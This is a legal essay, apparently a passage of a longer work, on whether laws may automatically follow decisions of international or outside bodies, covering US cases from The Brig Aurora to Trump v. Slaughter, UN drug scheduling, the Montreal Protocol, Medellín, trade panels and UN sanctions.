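The Court of Justice has since loosened the rule. A 2012 EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, ban short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Britain, then a member state, argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court upheld the power in 2014. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability, and only if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other authorities, and its bans were temporary. The Court also noted that ESMA was a public body created by the EU legislature, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*. It had considered an international body in a 1977 opinion on a proposed fund, shared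 with Switzerland, that would pay barge owners to take surplus vessels out of service on the Rhine. The agreement defined the fund's powers so precisely that the Court classed them as merely executive, so it did not have to decide whether the Community could give an international body real discretion.

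## Trigger or transfer: laws that depend on an outside finding

Legislators have long used triggers to get around the nondelegation objection. Congress writes the whole rule in advance, including the penalties, so nobody makes new law when the outside event happens. American courts have accepted this argument since 1813, although the events in the decided cases have become steadily less like plain facts. A defender of laws that follow international decisions can try to extend this reasoning to an IEA finding or a WHO declaration.

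### From a change of edict to a calculation of costs

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France both interfered with American shipping. Congress banned imports from both countries in 1809 and let the ban lapse in May 1810, but set conditions for reviving it. If either country changed its edicts by the following March so that they "cease to violate the neutral commerce of the United States", the President was to proclaim the fact. If the other country did not do the same within three months, the ban would revive against it. President Madison proclaimed on 2 November 1810 that France had complied. Britain had not, so the ban on British goods revived on 2 February 1811. The brig *Aurora* reached New Orleans from Liverpool that month, and officials seized its cargo.

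The Supreme Court decided the owner's challenge in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813). His lawyer, Joseph Ingersoll, argued that if a law revives only when the President proclaims something, the proclamation has "the force of a law". John Law, for the government, replied that Congress had merely settled "the evidence which should be admitted of a fact". Justice William Johnson agreed with the government in little more than a sentence, seeing no reason why Congress should not revive the ban "either expressly or conditionally, as their judgment should direct".

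Ingersoll also complained about notice. News of the proclamation reached Liverpool three days before the ship sailed, but merchants could not yet know whether Britain would change its edicts by February. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the ban took effect on 2 February. Anyone subject to a law triggered by events abroad faces a similar difficulty.

The event in this case was a foreign government's decision, so foreign decisions have been able to activate American penalties for two centuries. But Britain and France were deciding how to treat ships at sea, and Congress was reacting to their conduct. IEA members adopt a finding in order to activate one another's domestic duties, which looks more like a share in governing. The fact of repeal was also less certain than John Law suggested. Madison relied on a letter in which the French foreign minister announced a conditional repeal, and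 French officials went on seizing American ships. A more sceptical President could have read the same letter and issued no proclamation.

*Field v. Clark* (1892) extended the idea. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. If the President thought that a country exporting these goods was charging "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend free entry for that country's goods. Rates that Congress had listed in the Act, such as three cents a pound on coffee, would then apply. Importers of other goods argued that this clause gave away legislative power and made the whole Act invalid.

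The Supreme Court reviewed a century of statutes that had let Presidents open and close trade, and upheld the clause. The Court reasoned that Congress had fixed the duties and required suspension once the President found unequal treatment, so he was "the mere agent of the law-making department". He could choose how long a suspension lasted, but the majority treated that as a matter of enforcement.

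Justice Lucius Lamar and Chief Justice Melville Fuller disagreed, although they thought the rest of the Act could stand without the clause. They accepted the 1810 law as "purely contingent" because the President only had to determine whether an event defined by Congress had occurred. In 1890 Congress instead asked the President to judge whether another country's tariff policy was fair, and let him tax imports for as long as he thought just. Lamar described the clause more accurately than the majority did, because two honest Presidents with the same tariff tables could easily disagree about what was unreasonable. But the majority's view became law, and courts have since been able to treat some judgments as findings of fact.

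In *J. W. Hampton* (1928), the source of the intelligible-principle test, the President's finding determined the amount of the duty as well as when it took effect. After an investigation of American and German production costs, President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. This was the largest increase allowed, because Congress had capped any change at half the original rate. Congress had also required the Tariff Commission to investigate and hear interested parties first. Taft admitted that nobody could determine the difference in costs exactly, but he thought the difference Congress sought was "perfectly clear and perfectly intelligible".

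One of Taft's remarks supports international triggers more than anything else in the tariff cases. He wrote that Congress may let an official decide when a law takes effect, and that state legislatures often leave this to a vote of the residents of a district. Such a vote is a choice that nobody can check for correctness. Even so, he reasoned that the residents do not legislate, because the legislature has already made the law and set the condition for its taking effect.

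In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to federal tobacco rules that took effect at a market only if two-thirds of its growers approved. These cases are the closest precedents for treating a vote at an international body as a trigger. But the residents and growers voted on rules for themselves, while most delegates at an international body also vote on rules for other countries' citizens.

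Presidents have doubted that the precedents reach so far. Congress passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act in 2003 to keep diamonds that fund wars out of American trade. The Act was to take effect once the President certified that the World Trade Organization had granted a waiver or the Security Council had passed a suitable resolution. President George W. Bush signed it but objected that a duty to certify would raise a serious question of delegating legislative power to international bodies, and he announced that he would treat certification as discretionary. He was probably too cautious under the reasoning of *The Brig Aurora*, because Congress had written every rule in the Act and the international decision affected only its starting date.

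### Could somebody else check the finding?

Conditional laws would survive even the stricter limits on delegation that Gorsuch (2019) proposed in *Gundy v. United States*. Fact-finding is one of three tasks he would let Congress leave to others, even when the consequences are large. His examples include *The Brig Aurora* and the Brooklyn Bridge, which Congress allowed on condition that the Secretary of War found it would not obstruct East River shipping. He thought the tariff in *Hampton* arguably passed too, because Congress had chosen what to equalise, though the calculations were intricate.

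Besides asking who made the policy judgments, Gorsuch would ask whether a statute leaves the executive only findings of fact, and whether it names the relevant facts and the criteria for measuring them. His idea of a fact is fairly broad, and includes things that can't be measured the way the clearance under a bridge can. He suggested that Congress could have saved the law in *Gundy* by requiring all sex offenders convicted before its enactment to register and letting the Attorney General excuse those who posed no "imminent hazard to the public safety".

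A simpler version of the test is whether other people, given the same evidence and the words of the statute, could show that the finding was wrong. If so, it is a finding of fact, but if they could only say that they would have decided differently, it is a judgment of policy. Most findings contain some of each, so what matters is how much of the result depends on the policy judgment.

The IEA's finding of a 7 per cent oil shortfall is mostly factual, because another analyst with the same supply and consumption figures should arrive at roughly the same percentage. The Secretariat may also act on a loss that it reasonably expects, which is a forecast but can be checked against later figures. A statute that imposed a fixed cut in oil use whenever supplies fell by 7 per cent would closely resemble the 1810 law, but Congress did not enact one.

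Declaring a health emergency involves both fact and judgment. Anyone with access to the data can count the cases and the countries affected. Whether an outbreak is "extraordinary", and whether it may need a coordinated international response, depends partly on how much spread people should tolerate. The WHO's Director-General declared an emergency over mpox against the advice of most of his committee, though both sides had the same data and neither had miscounted. Lamar and Fuller would have called the decision a policy judgment. Under the majority's reasoning in *Field*, a court might accept it as a trigger if Congress had set out the consequences in detail.

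An evaluator can record that an AI model completed a particular simulated cyberattack in three attempts out of ten, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A finding that the model shows "worrisome" capabilities also requires a judgment about how much risk the public should bear for the sake of the model's benefits, and on Gorsuch's approach Congress has to make that judgment itself. It could do so by naming the tests and the failing scores in the statute, or by using a FLOP threshold, a limit on the arithmetic used in training, which an inspector can check against a developer's records. But fixed tests and thresholds go out of date quickly in this field, so the drafters would want to let the international body revise them, and the content of the rule would then change with the body's decisions.

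The test assumes that someone has the right to check the international body's finding. If no court may question that finding, a developer or an oil company gains little from an independent expert's ability to refute it. Judicial review was available in the tariff cases, but the judges were reluctant to second-guess a President's calculations.

### Rules that track a changing text

New Zealand's oil statute is an example of dynamic incorporation because it takes in every later amendment of the IEA agreement. Static incorporation fixes the text on the day of enactment. It raises no delegation problem, whoever wrote the text, because the legislators can read what they are adopting.

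In *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, Dorf (2008) accepts that dynamic incorporation delegates lawmaking power, but gives three reasons why legislatures choose it. It saves them from legislating again each time the foreign law changes, it can bring in better rules than they would have written, and it helps governments solve problems that need common standards.

A trigger is easier to defend because everyone can read the complete rule on the day it passes. In 1810 a merchant knew which goods the ban would cover and what he would lose by importing them, and was uncertain only whether it would come back. With dynamic incorporation, legislators adopt rules that someone else will write later, so they cannot know what conduct they are prohibiting. A critic can fairly say that no member of Congress voted on the particular prohibition a defendant is accused of breaking.

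Congress has nonetheless long used dynamic incorporation, sometimes in criminal law. Larkin (2015), in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, examines the Lacey Act, which makes it an offence to trade in wildlife, fish or plants taken in breach of foreign law. If Honduras changes its lobster regulations, an importer in Alabama may commit a crime by buying lobster that he could lawfully have bought a month earlier. Larkin assesses such delegations against the Constitution's procedure for passing statutes and its rules for appointing federal officers. Federal appeals courts have upheld the Act, mainly because Congress itself chose the policy of keeping illegally taken wildlife out of American trade.

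The US Supreme Court upheld a domestic version of this arrangement in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). Congress had applied each state's criminal law to military bases and other federal land inside that state, including any offences the state might create later. The majority held that Congress was continually adopting state law, not delegating its power to the states. Congress wanted federal land to have the same criminal law as the surrounding state, so it had made its policy choice when it decided to follow state law. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the states were now writing federal crimes.

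A defender of international rules can use the majority's argument in *Sharpnack*. If Congress's policy is that every country should apply the same list of banned goods, Congress carries out that policy by following the list. But the argument is broad enough to justify a statute that adopted every decision of a given international body, on the ground that Congress's policy was to agree with it. *Sharpnack* also concerned small areas of land and the laws of American states, whose voters are American citizens.

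Defenders often rely on the fact that a legislature can always repeal the statute. Dorf replies that this defense weakens as the formal and practical barriers to repeal rise, because dynamic incorporation then comes closer to a cession of sovereignty, with a loss for democracy. A treaty raises the barriers, since a government that stops following the outside rules also breaks a promise to other states.

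### How a UN vote can add a drug to American criminal law

The drug laws contain both kinds of device. Under 21 U.S.C. § 811, *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*, the Attorney General ordinarily adds a drug to one of five schedules by rule. The health department evaluates the scientific evidence, and its view on medical questions binds the Attorney General. Interested parties may demand a hearing, and the government must make findings about the drug's potential for abuse and its medical use.

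Paragraph (d)(1), the mandatory link to the drug treaties, removes these steps. It covers only treaties "in effect on October 27, 1970", and lets the Attorney General choose "the schedule he deems most appropriate" for meeting the obligation. Section 812 repeats the exemption by waiving the usual findings for these drugs. Paragraph (d)(1) was still in the U.S. Code as of 1 February 2026.

Under the main treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, the WHO reviews a substance and makes a recommendation. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 member states are elected by other governments at the UN, then accepts or rejects the recommendation by a simple majority of those present and voting. The Commission cannot add a drug that the WHO has not recommended. A decision binds each party when the UN notifies that party. A party has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social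 Council to review the decision, but must comply in the meantime.

In 2015, for example, the Commission added AH-7921, a synthetic opioid. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which acts for the Attorney General, then put the drug in Schedule I, the strictest category. It did so without taking public comments or making the usual findings, saying the statute left it no choice. Selling a Schedule I drug can bring up to 20 years in federal prison.

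Congress fixed the list of treaties, which is static incorporation, but each treaty contains a procedure for adding drugs, so the obligations keep growing. DEA's *Control required under international treaty*, the regulation that carries out the paragraph, refers to treaties in effect on 1 May 1971 and otherwise works the same way. The criminal penalties Congress wrote apply once a drug is named, as the 1890 duties applied once a country was named. In *Field*, though, Congress had listed the goods, whereas here a majority at the UN can name the drug and thereby describe a new crime.

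Congress was more careful when the United States prepared to join a second treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and tranquillisers. In the Psychotropic Substances Act of 1978, it declared that control of these drugs should follow existing American procedures, and it added paragraphs (2) to (5) to the same subsection.

| Stage | Narcotic drugs, paragraph (1) | Psychotropic substances, 1978 paragraphs |
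|---|---|---|
| Before the UN vote | Congress requires no public consultation | The health department publishes the proposal and invites comments |
| American position at the UN | The executive decides | The health secretary's recommendation binds the American delegate |
| After the vote | The Attorney General must issue an order | The health secretary checks whether existing controls are enough and, if they are not and he agrees with the UN, the ordinary procedure begins |
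| If the United States disagrees | It may seek review at the UN, but the Attorney General must still act | It may also accept the decision only in part, which leaves it with a minimum set of duties |
| If time runs short | The question does not arise | The Attorney General issues a temporary order in one of the two mildest schedules, limited to what the treaty requires |

Under the 1978 paragraphs, a UN vote mostly starts an American inquiry. Congress kept part of the mandatory link, because the temporary order is still compulsory. But it showed that the United States could meet its treaty obligations on drugs without letting a UN vote decide the outcome, although the procedure is slower and more complicated.

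Two American lawyers who work on drug regulation argued in 2023 that paragraph (1) is unconstitutional. They build on Judge James Ho's dissent in *Texas v. Rettig*, a case about a federal health rule that relied on standards set by a private body of actuaries. Ho found the rule especially offensive because it gave away real lawmaking power, an agency had done this without authority from Congress, and the recipient was private. The two lawyers consider the drug law worse because it concerns crimes and the UN is not accountable to American voters. The DEA also has no control over what the Commission decides.

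They add an argument from federalism. Harry Anslinger, the first head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, doubted in the 1930s that Congress could ban marijuana under its ordinary powers, and proposed to get the power from a treaty. He failed to win over other governments at Geneva in 1936. In 1967 he came out of retirement to urge the Senate to join the Single Convention, telling senators that treaty obligations would help "to resist legalized use of marihuana". On this account, American officials used the international rule to make a domestic policy harder for later voters to change.

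The comparison with *Rettig* has three weaknesses. Congress wrote the link to the treaties into the drug law, so one of Ho's three complaints does not apply. The Commission consists of governments, so it is hard to call it private. Ho's dissent also depends on the idea that several lawful features can add up to an unlawful delegation, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Consumers' Research* in 2025.

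Defenders can also argue that the UN has little discretion. The WHO must find that a new substance is liable to abuse and ill effects similar to those of drugs already on the list, or that it can be converted into one of those drugs. A pharmacologist could check most of these findings. Congress had this criterion before it when it passed the drug law, and the criterion is narrower than many that courts have upheld for domestic agencies. The Attorney General also chooses the schedule. This is a good answer to the charge that the statute lacks an intelligible principle, but a poor one to the complaint about who applies that principle. The Commission may reject a WHO recommendation for reasons of its own, while the Attorney General may not reject the Commission's decision to add a drug.

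The remaining reply is that Congress can repeal the paragraph and the United States can leave the treaty. Leaving is awkward, as Bolivia's case shows. Bolivia left the Single Convention in 2012 because the treaty prohibited chewing coca leaf, and rejoined a year later with a reservation on that point, over the objections of the United States and others.

No court had ruled on the delegation question when the two lawyers wrote, and they said that judges and scholars had overlooked the paragraph. The federal appeals court in Washington has narrowed the paragraph's reach, however. In *NORML v. DEA* (1977), a group campaigning to legalise marijuana asked the government to move the drug to a milder schedule or remove it from the schedules. The government refused, citing the treaty, without getting the health department's scientific evaluation. The court held that the treaty sets a minimum level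 of control and that the government must still get the evaluation when more than one schedule would meet that minimum.

To avoid the constitutional question, a judge could go further and read the words about treaties in effect in 1970 to cover only drugs already listed then. That reading would turn paragraph (1) into static incorporation, but it would also put the United States in breach of the treaty whenever the Commission added a drug and the ordinary American procedure took longer than the treaty allows.

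## Treaty-making, appointments and courts: objections from the separation of powers

The US Constitution provides two main procedures for making federal law. Both houses of Congress can pass a bill, which becomes law if the President signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The President can also make a self-executing treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. When an international body later makes a decision under a treaty, that decision goes through neither procedure. Critics conclude that if the decision binds Americans, it either amends the treaty without the Senate or makes law without Congress.

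A separate objection concerns appointments. The Constitution prescribes how the federal government must appoint the officials who exercise its power, and the members of international bodies are not appointed that way.

### The pesticide case

American judges came closest to accepting the objection about procedure in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005. They made an exception for "critical uses", but only "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production for them. Congress then amended the Clean Air Act to follow this schedule, and the Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt critical uses as far as the Protocol allows.

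In a separate decision in 1997, the parties allowed new production only if users had taken every technically and economically feasible step to reduce their need and existing stocks were insufficient. In 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November, but at a special meeting in March 2004 they allowed 8,942 tons. Of this, 7,659 tons could be new production, and the rest had to come from stocks. EPA's rule for 2005 authorised both amounts in full.

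The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the year's allowance, yet EPA had not subtracted them from new production or reserved them for critical users. The group's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The court dismissed the case for lack of standing. It reversed itself on rehearing because, on those figures, two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer as a result of the rule.

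NRDC lost anyway, because its whole argument assumed that the parties' decisions were law that EPA had to obey. Judge Raymond Randolph held that they were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that the parties meant their decisions to bind domestic courts. The decisions also did not interpret any unclear words in the Protocol, because it contained no conditions for critical uses. Randolph compared the critical-use exception to an "agreement to agree", which courts seldom enforce between private parties. He also noted that the other governments had met to set the 2006 exemptions without complaining about the American rule.

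He illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, France and Germany promise to save fuel without specifying how. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would think they had changed American law.

Randolph also gave a constitutional reason for reading the statute this way. If the decisions were law, Congress had either "delegated lawmaking authority to an international body" or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He thought either would raise serious constitutional problems, so he chose a reading that avoided them. The court therefore decided what one statute and one treaty mean. It did not decide that Congress lacks the power to make such decisions binding, and a later court could uphold a statute that did so expressly.

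Judge Harry Edwards wrote separately to keep the ruling narrow. He called the holding "precise and limited" and gave two grounds for it: the Protocol did not make the decisions binding in domestic courts, and the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term. His summary left out the constitutional warning. He compared the case with a 1975 one in which a court used a later agreement among airlines to help interpret an unclear phrase in an air travel treaty. On his approach, a later decision might still affect American law by clarifying what a treaty already says. He also stressed that the court had not settled whether an international tribunal's judgments are binding in domestic law when the United States has promised by treaty to comply with them.

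Critics of the ruling object to Randolph's description of the decisions as political commitments. They argue that the decisions bind in international law, because the Protocol bans methyl bromide and a country may produce it only to the extent that a decision permits. If a decision had no legal force, the exemption would have none either, and EPA's rule would have lacked a basis in the treaty. This argument seems right about the tonnage limit but is less convincing about the conditions, since the 2004 decision provided only that each country "should ensure" that it applied them. The court could have ruled for EPA on that wording without doubting that the tonnage limit was binding.

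The ruling also did not address adjustments to the Protocol, which are a clearer example of the problem. EPA and NRDC agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, so the judges had no reason to rule on them. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto", and the parties can adopt an adjustment without ratification. The methyl bromide deadline set in 1997 was an adjustment. Randolph's warning applies more strongly to adjustments than to decisions, because Congress expressly adopted adjustments in advance. For methyl bromide, Congress had avoided this problem by tying EPA to the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

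### Why a World Court judgment did not bind Texas

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished international from domestic legal force more clearly than it had two years earlier. José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row in Texas for murdering two teenage girls. The police had not told him that a treaty, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, entitled him to have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest. Texas courts held that he had raised this too late. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, ruled in a case brought by Mexico that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. It held that American courts had to review their convictions and sentences regardless of state deadlines.

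Everyone agreed that the judgment bound the United States in international law, but Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, held that it was not domestic law because none of the three treaties behind it gave it that status. An optional protocol to the consular convention let the ICJ hear disputes but did not mention the effect of its judgments. Article 94 of the UN Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply", which Roberts read as a promise that governments would act later, not an instruction to their courts. The ICJ's statute makes a judgment binding only between the states in the case.

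Roberts also relied on the Charter's remedy when a state ignores an ICJ judgment. The winning state can go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If American courts had to apply ICJ judgments automatically, the veto would be useless, and he did not believe that the President and Senate had agreed to that in 1945. Medellín's side also could not name any country whose courts treated these judgments as binding.

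President George W. Bush had meanwhile directed state courts to carry out the judgment, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so. The Senate consents to a treaty that is not self-executing on the understanding that the treaty will not change domestic law by itself, and only Congress can then give it that effect. This limits the common defence that an international body's decision always reaches citizens through an American official, because the official's order binds people only if a statute or the Constitution gives him power to issue it.

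Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, dissented and would have enforced the judgment. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case* quotes Carolyn Lamm, a specialist in international disputes, who thought the dissent had read the treaties correctly.

### How clearly Congress must speak

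In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* (2009), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern, argued that the *Medellín* decision makes most sense as a rule about delegation. He pointed to two puzzles in it. The majority asked for something like a clear statement that the ICJ's judgments would have domestic effect, although the dissenters were right that the Court had not previously required one before enforcing a treaty. The majority also refused to let the President override state law, although the Court had let other Presidents do so in foreign affairs.

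He argued that both puzzles disappear once one sees that Medellín wanted American courts to obey an outside decision-maker. Requiring clear language makes such grants of power harder to enact, so legislators have to notice what they are giving away and defend it. Letting the President approve such grants alone would remove that protection.

Roberts gave this reading some support when he wrote that he would have expected governments to state clearly any intention to let ICJ judgments displace local procedure. But he denied that he required particular words, calling that charge "a caricature of the Court's opinion", and told judges to ask whether the treaty's terms showed that the President and Senate had meant it to have domestic effect. A lower court could follow *Medellín* by reading the treaty's text carefully, without applying any special rule to international bodies.

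The majority did accept that the United States can give an international judgment domestic force. Roberts wrote that a promise to do so can be "a treaty obligation like any other", if it is consistent with the Constitution. He cited a statute that requires federal courts to enforce an investment tribunal's money awards as if a state court had issued them. Those awards settle claims between particular parties who agreed to arbitrate, so the statute gives limited support for giving domestic force to rules that an international body makes for everyone.

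McGinnis described four positions on what the Constitution requires after Congress has spoken clearly:

| Position | When may an international body's decisions bind Americans directly? |
|---|---|
| Administrative law | Whenever a statute or treaty clearly authorises it |
| Categorical prohibition | Never |
| Categorical permission | Whenever Congress or the treaty-makers choose, since there is no serious constitutional problem |
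| Treaty only | When two-thirds of the Senate has approved the grant in a treaty |

McGinnis preferred the treaty-only position, partly as the best reading of the original Constitution and partly because a two-thirds requirement should block grants whose benefits are doubtful. One awkward result is that the trade panels of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) might well be unconstitutional, as McGinnis thought, because Congress approved the agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. His rule would not affect the oil and sanctions statutes, because it covers only decisions that change Americans' rights or duties without the approval of the President or Congress.

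The complaint that a later decision amends a treaty is much weaker when the treaty clearly authorises such decisions. If senators approve a treaty under which a body may set annual quotas, the body does not amend the treaty by setting one. Under the whaling convention of 1946, for example, the commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters vote. A government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change, so the President also has a say each time. The complaint remains strong where a body can rewrite a treaty's basic obligations and a country has no right to opt out.

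The complaint about lawmaking is harder to answer. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel the Attorney General's decision to allow a foreigner to stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the President. Federal agencies constantly change legal rights without following that process, but the Court explained that they are executing a statute, not legislating.

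A defender of an automatic link can use the same explanation, but it raises a different objection. If the body's members are executing an American statute, they are exercising the executive power of the United States, and the Constitution limits who may do that.

### Inspectors and trade panels

Under the Appointments Clause of Article II, the President nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be appointed in one of these ways. Critics argue that members of international bodies exercise such authority if their decisions bind Americans, but that other governments or an international secretariat choose most of these members.

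Lawyers argued over the objection in the 1990s, when the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty lets inspectors from an organisation in The Hague visit private chemical plants, and lets one country demand an inspection of a site in another. John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in 1998 that entering and searching private property is a government power, so the inspectors had to be appointed as federal officers. Otherwise, he thought, Congress could transfer law enforcement to people whom no American official had chosen.

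Defenders such as the legal scholar David Golove answered that the clause covers only people who hold an office of the United States. On this view, an international inspector works for all the treaty's members and exercises their pooled authority. In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on constitutional questions, also read the clause as limited to positions within the federal government.

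This answer fits the word "Officers", but it would let Congress avoid the clause by giving a power to outsiders. Congress's 1998 statute carrying out the treaty provides a better defence of the inspections. If a plant's owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant from an American judge, and the President may refuse an inspection that he thinks would threaten national security. The inspectors report what they find, but they cannot fine or prosecute anyone.

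The trade panels are a harder case because their decisions bind American agencies. When the Commerce Department imposes an extra duty on imports that it considers unfairly cheap or subsidised, importers and foreign producers can normally challenge it in a federal court. The United States and Canada agreed in 1988 that a five-person panel could review such duties on each other's goods instead. Chapter 19 of NAFTA extended this to Mexico, and the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 kept the panels. The two governments each choose two members, then agree on the fifth or draw lots. The panel decides whether the agency followed its own country's law and, if it did not, sends the case back to the agency.

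A panel reviewing an American duty therefore applies American law to a decision of the American government, which is ordinarily a federal judge's task. Two or three of its members are foreigners. The Senate confirms none of the members, and no American court reviews the panel's ruling on the duty.

Defenders reply that panellists serve for a single case. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court treated an officer as someone who both holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority, so a temporary panellist may not need appointment under the Appointments Clause. This argument is reasonable, but it would not apply to a permanent council or secretariat. Critics also argue that the panels take work from federal judges, who have life tenure under Article III. Defenders have a stronger answer to this objection, because courts have long let Congress assign disputes about import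 duties to officials who are not judges.

No court has resolved the question. Congress allowed constitutional challenges to the panel system only in the D.C. Circuit. That court dismissed one in 1997 because the group that brought it lacked standing, and another in 2006 after the United States and Canada had settled the underlying lumber dispute.

Section 1516a(g)(7) of title 19 of the U.S. Code requires the agency to act consistently with the panel's decision within the time the panel sets. A second subparagraph, which takes effect only if a court holds this duty unconstitutional, lets the President accept the panel's decision "as a whole". The agency then has to follow the decision only if he accepts it.

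The fallback would make the mandatory link discretionary without new legislation, and it would put appointed and removable American officials between the panel and the result. How much protection this gives depends on how Presidents use it. When Ronald Reagan put the Canadian agreement into effect, he signed an order accepting all panel decisions in advance in case the fallback ever applied. A general acceptance like this satisfies the words of the statute, but it is hard to call it a presidential judgment on any particular decision.

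### Decision-makers the President cannot dismiss

The argument about appointments became more important in June 2026, when the Supreme Court expanded the President's power to remove officials. Under a law passed by Congress, the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, could be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities.

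In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld a commissioner's dismissal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed limits on the grounds for removing commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. Otherwise, Roberts argued, voters would not know whom to blame. He classed making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing to enforce the law as executive work. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, quoted by Ballotpedia, argued that the Constitution's text and history let Congress limit the grounds for removal.

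Roberts's reasoning helps critics of laws that automatically follow international bodies' decisions, though he did not discuss such bodies. If Congress gave a foreign council's orders direct force against American companies, the council would be doing much of what he described as executive work. Even when a law protects an FTC commissioner, the President can fire her for misconduct, but he could not remove a foreign delegate at all.

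The defenders' best reply comes from the end of the majority opinion, where Roberts limited the ruling to people within the President's "general administrative control". Foreign delegates have never been the President's subordinates. But Roberts also wrote that Congress may not take executive power from the President by placing it in independent agencies, and a court that took this seriously would probably object more strongly to giving that power to an international body.

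He left room for "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch", and gave the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, as a possible example. On the same day, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court refused to let the President dismiss a Federal Reserve governor. Defenders of international tribunals can also point to tradition. Under the Jay Treaty of 1794, commissions of Americans and Britons settled claims between the two countries, with the last member sometimes chosen by lot. That history supports tribunals that decide what one government owes another, but it gives little support to a body that regulates private companies.

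Roberts also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside Article III, such as the Tax Court, from removal. The trade panels resemble those courts more than they resemble the FTC, so they may be safer than a body that makes general rules.

Statutes that leave the decision to an American official are easier to defend after *Slaughter*. Roberts contrasted executive power with work "of an investigative and informative nature", and an IEA finding or a WHO declaration is closer to the latter when it only informs an official's choice. Since the President can now dismiss nearly any official who makes that choice, voters can hold him responsible for it. Statutes that require officials to follow an international body's decision remain open to challenge, because the power to fire an Attorney General is of little use to a President when Congress has ordered the Attorney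 General to carry out a UN vote.

The ruling also affects the remedy. When the Court has found that Congress unlawfully protected an official from removal, it has usually struck out the protection and left the agency running under the President's control. A court cannot do that with an international body, so a successful challenge would have to end the domestic legal force of the body's decisions, though the country would still be bound by the treaty.

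## Security Council sanctions and the rights of the people they bind

Arguments about delegation and appointments have rarely won in court. People under UN sanctions have done better by relying on their own rights, above all the right to have a judge hear their case. Between 2008 and 2016 they won cases against the governments of Britain, Canada and Switzerland and against the European Union.

Most of these cases concern one list. After Al-Qaida bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, the Security Council ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's funds, and in 2000 it extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and people associated with him. A committee of all fifteen Council members decides who those people are. It works by consensus and can list someone who has never been charged with a crime. For most of the 2000s it told listed people very little about the evidence against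 them, and any one member could block a removal.

### The British freezing orders

The UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010) dealt with five men living in Britain. Three were brothers from East London whom the police had never arrested or charged over terrorism. In August 2007 the Treasury told them by letter that it suspected them of helping terrorists and had frozen everything they owned. Anyone who paid even a bus fare for them without a Treasury licence then risked prosecution. By the time of the hearing, all three brothers' marriages had broken down and two of the brothers had disappeared.

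The Treasury was using two Orders that ministers had made under the United Nations Act 1946, without a vote in Parliament. The Terrorism Order carried out Resolution 1373, which the Security Council passed 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution required every state to freeze the funds of people who commit or assist terrorist acts, and left each state to identify them. The Order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect. The Al-Qaida Order automatically froze the British assets of anyone on the UN list, without any such test.

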